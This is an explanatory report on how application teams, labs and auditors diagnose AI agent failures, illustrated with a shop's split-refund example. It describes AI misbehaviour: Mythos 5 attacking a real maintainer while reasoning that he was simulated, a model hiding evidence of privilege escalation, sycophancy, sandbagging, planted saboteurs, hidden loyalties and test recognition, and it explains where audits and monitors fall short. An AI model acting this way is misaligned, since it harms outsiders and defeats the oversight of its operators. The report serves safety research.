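| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 solved nearly twice as many tasks as DeepSeek, but a team that used only Codex CLI might conclude that MiniMax M3 was the weaker of the two. The same study found a failure that a team could easily mistake for negligence by the model. Kimi K2.7 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was about to act, then produced neither an action nor a message. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in one scaffold, 6.75% in another, and none in the other two.

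Model choice often affects overall pass rates more than scaffold choice does. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), pass rates spanned 16.8 percentage points across twelve models in one scaffold, but only 4.9 points across five scaffolds running GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7. Part of this difference may arise because twelve results tend to spread more widely than three or five.

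An overall pass rate can also hide a scaffold's effect on how a model fails. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that in one scaffold, a GLM model acted too early in 66% of cases. In another, it acted too early in 29% of cases but failed to act in 37%, so its total failure rate hardly changed. The shop should therefore count split refunds separately in its reruns, not just the total number of refunds that went wrong.

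### Can a model find the deciding step?

A person can probably find the step likely at fault in the boots refund within a minute. This is harder when several agents share a task, because the trace may have hundreds of steps and an early mistake may do no visible harm until much later.

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of such failures, has 14 failure modes, derived from 150 traces and later applied to many more. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST's main lesson is that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual model errors. That is a good reason not to blame the model by default.

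But such a label doesn't establish a cause. In Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, researchers applied MAST to 310 traces of IT work and found that incorrect verification, such as declaring success too soon, was the strongest predictor of failure. Yet Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's creators often found verification failures in successful runs too. Someone would have to correct the verification step and rerun the task to learn whether it caused a particular failure.

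Models are still poor at naming the exact step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When test set, on which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and its best method found the agent in 51.1% of runs and the exact step in 24.1%. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 raised step accuracy to about 30%.

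The low score for steps is partly explained by the fact that people often disagree about which step was at fault. When two people independently annotated the same run, they chose the same step only about 40% of the time. The score for agents is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the agent most often to blame in that type of task would be right in about 40% of runs. In an extreme example from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a judge named the right agent 60% of the time and the right step only 7% of the time.

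High scores can also be misleading. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of its agent systems the written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Judges trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained judges scored 56% to 59% and lost at most nine points. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports scores as a gain over a guess based on position alone.

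An application team can best use a judge's answer as a shortlist of steps to rerun. Even when the answer names the agent that made the mistake, it doesn't show that the model was at fault. If the shop's planner and policy checker run on the same model and the planner makes the mistake, the cause could still be the planner's instructions.

### Giving the same moment to other models

TraceDance, by Min and colleagues, searches traces with programs that need little compute and has a model confirm the candidates. It can also turn the cases it finds into tests of other models. It cuts each trace just before the undesirable behaviour and gives another model everything up to that point, including the original instructions and tool definitions but not the first model's reasoning. The new model writes one turn. Three LLM judges score that turn from 0 to 5 against criteria for the behaviour, and an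 average of 4 or more is a pass.

This is close to the fourth step of the shop's procedure, because the recorded scaffold stays fixed while the model changes. It resembles OpenAI's deployment simulation, except that it starts from known failures instead of a random sample.

A developer describes the behaviour in plain language. If no existing search program fits, a model writes one, a second model reviews it, and the system tests and revises it for up to five rounds. For each successful request, the system on average ran search programs on sessions about 128,000 times, sent 706 candidates to the cheap model and produced 40 test cases. It fulfilled 102 of 107 suitable requests and turned down all 32 unsuitable ones. It produced 4,125 test cases from coding and general office work.

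The accuracy is decent but uneven. Min and colleagues had a model read some sessions directly for three behaviours to see what the search programs miss. The programs had found 100%, 76% and 63% of the cases the model found. The judges agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts 81% of the time, but a judge that failed every response would have agreed 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 between the judges and humans, compared with 0.31 between two human annotators.

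Nine models passed an average of 26.7% of the cases, from 22.9% for Qwen3.7-Max to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Every case comes from a moment at which another model had already gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Only about 38% of failed responses, or roughly 28% of all responses, repeated the original behaviour. Most of the other failures avoided it but handled the situation poorly in some other way.

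The results for single behaviours are more useful for deciding whether the model is at fault. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60.2% of the cases about claiming that tests had passed, and no other model passed more than 39.5%. All nine models had the same context, so the difference must come largely from the models themselves. But when the right response was to read the log of a failed job before retrying, the average pass rate was 0.6%. All these models could share the weakness, or the scaffold or the scoring criteria could be responsible, and a team can't tell which by swapping models.

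The comparison also lacks a rerun of the original model. Most of the traces came from ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 models, which were not among the nine. Without that baseline, a team can't tell whether a new model that behaves well is better or the original would also have behaved well on a second try.

Replaying one turn avoids having to rebuild the user's files, accounts and tools, but it leaves out everything that happens next. A good response may fail when the software carries it out, and a model that starts by planning may do the right thing afterwards. Responses that began with a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same cases, and most of the to-do list responses contained no other action to grade. In the boots refund, a single turn would contain only a request to refund $70, which could be a legitimate partial refund. The agent completes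 the workaround only when it requests another $70.

### A full investigation: Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute went much further after an incident during one of its security tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model called the people it targeted "personas", so a natural explanation was that it had mistaken them for part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether it had, and whether the mistake would have been reasonable.

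The researchers began just before a key step in the original run. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers produced one at that point. It contained words like "persona" and "sim", which could have misled the model, so they substituted neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. The model continued the task for up to 50 turns without internet access, while another model invented the tool results. Separately, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

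Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, the attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the later attacks. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often plainly bad. For example, it cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many real projects have one. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, which also counts against inability as the cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

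They then gave the same situation to other models. Of the seven in their main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in cases where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

One recreated incident can't show how general a behaviour is, so the researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated security exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

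| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The behaviour also appeared in models other than Mythos 5 and in set-ups other than the original, but its rate varied greatly between models. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model objected to the attack. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with a larger context window.

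These conclusions are limited because models may behave differently when they treat a scenario as simulated. A model that treats nothing as real may attack more readily than it would in actual use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the others in under 10%. Conversely, a model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, but newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

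Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. This seems right, since Mythos 5's output had described real people in much the same way. OpenAI has also reported signs of such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real.

The institute had the models' full reasoning and Anthropic's close cooperation. It could show that the model was at fault. It also suspected that training had rewarded convenient conclusions, but had no data on training to test this. An application team would lack that data too, and usually wouldn't have the full reasoning either. But it could easily ask the model direct questions, as the institute did. The team could copy the conversation up to the point where the shop's agent splits the refund, and ask the model in that copy whether two refunds of $70 would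 comply with its instructions. If the model usually answers no, but splits the refund when it continues the task, it probably hasn't misunderstood the rule.

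## Which failures would application teams still miss?

Application teams mostly notice failures through user ratings, complaints, failed checks and flags from an LLM judge, but some alignment failures trigger none of these. A team can't rerun a failure or question the model about it until somebody has noticed it.

### Behaviour that users reward

Flattery can raise the ratings that a team relies on to find problems, as GPT-4o's sycophantic update did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time. The version without special instructions scored 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic one scored 8.7%. But when people used the four versions to discuss policy or improve their emails, they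 rated the accurate version the least respectful and least satisfying.

The strongly sycophantic version didn't get significantly better ratings than the version without special instructions, so users seem to have lowered their ratings for disagreement more than they raised them for extra flattery. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, but a team that chose between these versions by satisfaction score would reject the most accurate one.

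Many people also choose a flattering assistant when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for conversations on Claude.ai that could distort users' beliefs or replace their own judgement, for example by confirming a user's belief that someone was persecuting them. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe signs of this received more thumbs-up than average. Some of those users may have wanted to defer to the assistant.

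A team that looks for flattery can detect it, for example by testing whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user objects. But ratings and A/B tests alone won't prompt anyone to write that test.

### Behaviour that the trace disguises

Someone can see every action in a trace and still misunderstand what the model was doing. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain higher privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Someone reading only the commands might mistake the removal for routine cleanup.

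Researchers at Anthropic also had evidence from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates a model's internal activity into text. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the NLA sometimes invents details, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal problems that don't show in its actions, but application teams often can't get the full reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an AI auditor could find biases planted in models. When the auditor had no access to the models' internals, it succeeded more often if the model's reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A team that receives only the final answer doesn't have this evidence.

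### Harm to people outside the application

Suppose the shoe shop's agent falsely blames a courier for a late delivery. The trace contains the accusation, but the customer is satisfied, the shop loses nothing and the courier never finds out, so nobody complains.

Sharma and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind. Claude gave definitive verdicts on people who weren't in the conversation, calling them "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told users what to do about the relationship. It also wrote romantic messages for users to send, some with manipulation tactics. The researchers couldn't observe what happened to the people being judged or messaged, so the study doesn't show how much harm this did.

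The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is a clearer case, because the police learned of it only from Anthropic. To catch such cases, a team needs a grader that checks what its agent does to outsiders, and customers are unlikely to ask for one.

### Patterns spread across customers

In Sharma and colleagues' study, the most common severe problem was a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a company with 10,000 similar conversations a month would have fewer than ten cases, and might dismiss them as a few odd customers. Anthropic had 1.5 million conversations and software that grouped similar ones, so it could recognise recurring patterns. Over a year of user feedback, it also saw the problems become more common, though the kinds of users who gave feedback may have changed. The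 rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health, so a company that specialises in those subjects would have a better chance of noticing the problems.

Other patterns are invisible to a single customer, however much traffic it has, because they appear only when the model's behavior is compared across customers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, so no other company would see the problem in its own traffic.

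In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. Two of them committed clear sabotage in less than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks. The researchers conclude that it would be hard to tell such models from harmless ones without data from the right setting, which for these models was inside the lab.

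### Mistakes that the judge shares

When the simulated bank's assistant miscounted days, the second copy that reviewed its work presumably miscounted too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This differs from favoring related models, because an impartial judge can also make this mistake.

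A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

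Using a different kind of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when a cheaper, specialised judging model was confident but wrong, LLM judges nearly always made the same error. Unanimous approval from a panel of automated judges is therefore weak evidence unless the team has checked the panel against human labels or records such as bank payments.

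### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested how much access an auditor needs to find a problem that a model hides. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide that it did this. The model developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditors had to name the single objective behind them.

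Four human teams tried to find a model's objective, and three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not. Application teams usually have only API access too. One team's failure isn't strong evidence, though, and because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

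Anthropic has since given the same task to AI auditors, which can repeat it many times. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and the others from its later work on NLAs.

| Auditor's access | How often it found the objective |
|---|---|
| Chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data (2025) | 13%, or 42% when many auditors pooled their findings |
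| Older interpretability tools, no training data (2026) | Under 3% |
| NLA, no training data (2026) | 12–15% |

Access to training data apparently made a large difference until NLAs partly replaced it. But even with an NLA, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a successful audit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Before they trained the model to conceal its objective, automated questioning got it to reveal the objective. After that training it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective. A lab that had kept the earlier version could have learned the objective by questioning it, but customers receive only the released version.

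Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to undo the concealment by adding a small trained component to the weights. The rebuilt model's answers then revealed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with 2 without the component, but never the objective behind them.

The results for outsiders are better in AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues hid one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool that didn't use internals, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs, more often than with any interpretability tool they tested. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, which needs the weights, reached 59%.

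However, the investigator knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. The best tool also has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which a commercial API may not allow. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Outsiders do much worse when a behaviour has a narrow trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations with the trigger. Five standard ways of questioning the models never revealed the behaviour, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor also knew which politician to ask about, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending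 on the model and method. An LLM that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely as they became rarer.

### What insiders and outsiders can each learn

Labs have a clear advantage in explaining a behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Any customer would have spotted this, but Anthropic needed NLAs and access to the training data to find the cause.

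Access to a model's internal activity is less useful for detecting kinds of dishonesty that nobody has labelled before. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four open-weight models and measured them by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. With 3,000 example transcripts, detectors scored 0.90 without access to the models' internal activity and 0.98 with access to one layer of it. The average score of detectors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new types of lie.

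Outsiders can answer some questions with more data alone. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently simple classifiers treated two groups, extra queries helped more than access to the classifiers' internals. Similarly, an application team can estimate how often a visible behaviour occurs by sampling more outputs.

Application teams also know where to look for failures. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) found that effective audits of language models depended on hints about the undesired behaviour. A team's domain experts can supply such hints or recognise the failure themselves. In AuditBench, one model hard-coded the answers to impossible programming tests. An interpretability tool pointed the investigator to programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A programmer who had to maintain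 the code could have found the hard-coded answers by reading it.

The shoe shop can also compare what its agent reports with the bank's records, which the agent doesn't write, and it knows what it has authorised. If a manager approved a $140 refund by phone, the trace would look like a violation to the lab, and only the shop could explain that the refund was approved.

Most independent auditors have neither the lab's tools nor the shop's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often have only API access, which they get at the developer's discretion.

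### Can consequences expose a deceptive model?

These advantages may not help much if a model deceives people deliberately, because it can choose when to misbehave. Suppose the shop's agent would divert money in one of every 200 ordinary conversations, but never in one that looked like a test. The usual sample-size calculation wouldn't help offline, because even a very large test set would contain no failures unless some cases passed for real conversations. The agent also writes the messages and summaries that a judge reads, and the shop can't inspect the agent's internals.

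The most worrying evidence concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours, the second team had wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it had classified only one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like honest mistakes. An application team would probably conclude that the model wasn't good enough and switch to a different one.

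However, deception has to achieve something. If the agent diverts money, the money is missing from an account, whatever the agent wrote. The shop can reconcile every payment at the end of the month, so the agent can't avoid the check by guessing which conversations someone will read. Live traffic also contains triggers that an auditor wouldn't think of. Lamerton and Roger's models hid their loyalty when questioned, but revealed it in most conversations with the kind of user that triggered it.

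Models also seem less likely to suspect a test in real use. Using NLAs, Anthropic found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, where it never said so. On real Claude.ai conversations, the figure was under 1%. That makes live records more informative than offline tests, although a model could still behave well while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

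The pessimistic argument is therefore too strong, because the model doesn't control all the evidence. It also proves less about application teams in particular than it seems to, because insiders with access to weights and training also did badly at detecting sandbagging. Some harmful models are easier to detect. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models within two hours, though nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. Two of the saboteurs didn't stand out in the average scores, but the auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Application teams can score their own traces and read the highest-scoring ones in the same way.

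But the reply relies too heavily on somebody eventually seeing the consequences. The consequences may be irreversible by then, as when an agent has already passed a customer's data to a stranger. They may fall on someone who can't connect them to the application, or be spread over so many customers that each sees only an occasional error. In Lamerton and Roger's scenario, the user might welcome the encouragement and never report it.

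Checking consequences helps least when a model withholds effort, because a mediocre analysis leaves no record of the better one the model could have written. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, although it sometimes improved the harmless models as well. An application team can try this only if the developer lets it train the model, and only on tasks where it already has a correct answer to demonstrate.

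## How much of its customers' traffic can a model developer see?

When the shoe shop's agent falsely confirms a refund, the message passes through the model developer's computers before it reaches the customer. If the developer stores and searches that traffic, it might find the failure without the shop's help. If the developer deletes the conversation immediately, the shop may have the only complete record. OpenAI left API traffic out of its deployment simulation, so the shop can't assume a lab is studying conversations like its own.

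### The ordinary terms

API terms usually limit what a model developer may do with its customers' data. OpenAI's guide to its data controls states that since March 2023 the company has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the logs are needed to protect someone from harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except when it needs them to meet legal duties or enforce its usage policy.

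Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer processes a request, returns the reply and keeps neither. OpenAI offers this only to approved customers. Automated checks still run on each request, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. Some services don't qualify for ZDR, including OpenAI's hosted tool for running evaluations, which stores data until the customer deletes it.

A small shop would probably be on the ordinary terms, so the developer would have up to a month of the shop's conversations. But the developer keeps these logs to enforce its usage policies, which restrict what customers do with the model. A system that looks for fraud or cyberattacks by users would probably not flag a false refund confirmation by the model.

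Thirty days is also a short time. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own security incidents, and could do so only because it had kept the records.

### The dispute over 30 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required 30-day data retention for both, on every platform that offered them. The rule mainly affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged the content, and a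 tamper-proof log recorded each access.

Many customers objected anyway. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some of the reasons Anthropic heard from more than 100 companies. A company that trusts another vendor with its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Rules may also limit who can read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so these companies wanted their own staff to do any human review.

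These objections are reasonable even if Anthropic's security is excellent, because a bank may not be allowed to let any outsider read a client's file. Scott DePasquale, who heads a risk centre for large US banks, said that eight of its members worked with Anthropic on questions including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Agents make the problem harder because, as Willing points out, an agent that moves through a company's systems can come across far more confidential information than a model that processes one customer service transcript.

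In August, Anthropic was still defending its policy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said it expected the policy to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might indicate a cyberattack.

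Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It also offered eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models until EFS was ready.

Anthropic gave up its demand to hold the data itself but still argues that monitoring needs a record of past requests, so the change is only partly the reversal that Willing describes. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point about PSP in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something over time. As a result, "zero data retention" now sometimes means that the customer keeps the data and the developer's software analyses it.

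### What customers could use by December

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that EFS had entered public beta. EFS works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), support for Microsoft Foundry, which Anthropic had included in its September plans, was still to come.

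By default, Anthropic still retains data from its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the temporary ZDR option to eligible customers' "own internal business applications", though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. An agent that serves the public, like the shoe shop's, would apparently not qualify.

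OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper. The white paper has evidently been published, because OpenAI's guide refers readers to the paper's Appendix A. The guide also lists ZDR with PSP as available, but doesn't give the number of customers using it.

OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from specific customers for particular models after giving written notice. It may then store their content encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation and let its staff read it. OpenAI can regain access to some traffic this way, but these powers are for enforcing its rules, not for studying how its models behave.

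### Who holds the data and who gets the alert

The table compares the two systems as the companies describe them, for a customer that stores its own data.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls |
| Who controls access | The customer, with its own encryption keys | The customer |
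| What analyses it | Automated systems, over a rolling window of traffic | Automated systems, across related interactions |
| What the developer learns | Not specified, but flags go directly to the customer | The category and severity of an alert |
| What the customer gets | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| Who can read the content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

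Suppose a bank's agent finds a password in an unrelated file and uses it to enter a database, much as the PocketOS agent used a stray token. Under EFS, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The bank's prompts and the model's outputs go into the bank's own cloud storage. Anthropic and the cloud provider keep no copy after the transfer.
2. The bank encrypts the data with its own keys and decides who may open it.
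3. The automated monitor reads the data and compares activity across sessions and accounts.
4. If it detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which the bank can collect from its storage or through an API.
5. The bank's security staff find the conversations in their own records and work out what happened.

According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the content, and nobody uses it to train models or classifiers. This protects the bank, but it also prevents Anthropic from using the bank's confirmed cases to improve its detector. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment.

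EFS lets a customer choose separately whether to use its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a customer can revoke its key, and that the cloud provider's audit log records each operation Anthropic performs with the key.

PSP follows a similar sequence, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version in which OpenAI stores the content. The customer controls the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. In both versions, OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against an account. The customer can investigate using its own records and share some of the content to appeal or explain what it was doing.

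Customers still have to trust that only the automated systems read their data. Gogia considers the design workable and thinks verification is the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes techniques such as remote attestation. Remote attestation lets a customer check what software a distant computer is running. Tetali argues that such techniques offer stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

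### People who misuse models, or agents that misbehave?

Both companies designed these systems mainly to catch people who misuse models. Anthropic's examples of what EFS looks for are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Its strongest evidence for monitoring across sessions, an Anthropic report cited by Pogorelec, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

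But both companies also mention misaligned agents. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, which fits the definition of an alignment failure well if the agent received the order and could have obeyed it. Anthropic refers to "autonomous misbehavior", and Pogorelec reports that EFS can help identify agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

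The systems will probably be best at catching misaligned behavior that resembles an attack. The PocketOS agent's search for a key might trigger an alert, because a thief would do the same. But a split refund looks like two ordinary payments, and a false refund confirmation looks like any other polite message. Neither company's announcement mentions a category for such failures.

Monitoring across requests wouldn't help much with these two failures. Each request already contains the conversation so far, so the developer could compare the agent's message with the tool results by looking at a single request. Monitoring across requests would help more if a user told one agent to stop and another agent, working in a separate session, carried on.

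The alert also needs to reach whoever can fix the cause. If a thief has stolen the bank's credentials, the bank's security staff can revoke them. If the model misbehaved, the staff can shut down the agent, but only the developer can retrain the model. Under EFS, the bank might fix its own problem while Anthropic learns nothing about the cause.

### What a category and a severity can tell a researcher

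Suppose OpenAI receives an alert about the bank's agent with the category "unauthorised access" and the severity "high". (The category is invented, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the real ones.) The agent might have taken the password on its own initiative or because an employee told it to. An intruder might also have been using the bank's account, or the bank might have been testing its own defences. The alert would look the same in all four cases, but only the first is an alignment failure.

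An alignment researcher would also have no conversation to replay, so only the bank could rerun the decision or question the model about it. Gogia says zero data retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer instead of removing it.

Alerts are more useful in large numbers. OpenAI keeps usage statistics that contain no customer content, so it could calculate how many alerts it receives per million requests. Unlike any single customer, it could also see whether that rate jumped across hundreds of unrelated customers as each switched to a new model. If it did, the model would be a more likely cause than any one scaffold.

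However, false alarms can hide such a change. For a failure that occurs 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 101 alerts per 100,000 replies. If a new model tripled the failure rate, alerts would rise only to about 104. Over 100 million replies, this increase would be too large to attribute to chance, but a small change in what customers ask could easily have the same effect.

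Reviewers could separate real failures from false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that human review adds value for this reason, but under EFS the reviewers work for the customer. If they recorded their verdicts and shared only the totals, the developer could estimate a failure rate without seeing any conversations. The developer would still need at least one example to find out what the model was doing, and the customer would have to choose to send it.

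## How can a finding reach the developer and change the model?

Suppose the shoe shop has confirmed that its new model splits refunds, and the shop wants to tell the developer. The shop has to find a channel that accepts reports of this kind of problem, and someone at the developer has to understand the report well enough to act on it. Several channels exist, but most suit large customers or security researchers better than a small shop.

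### Where a team can send a report

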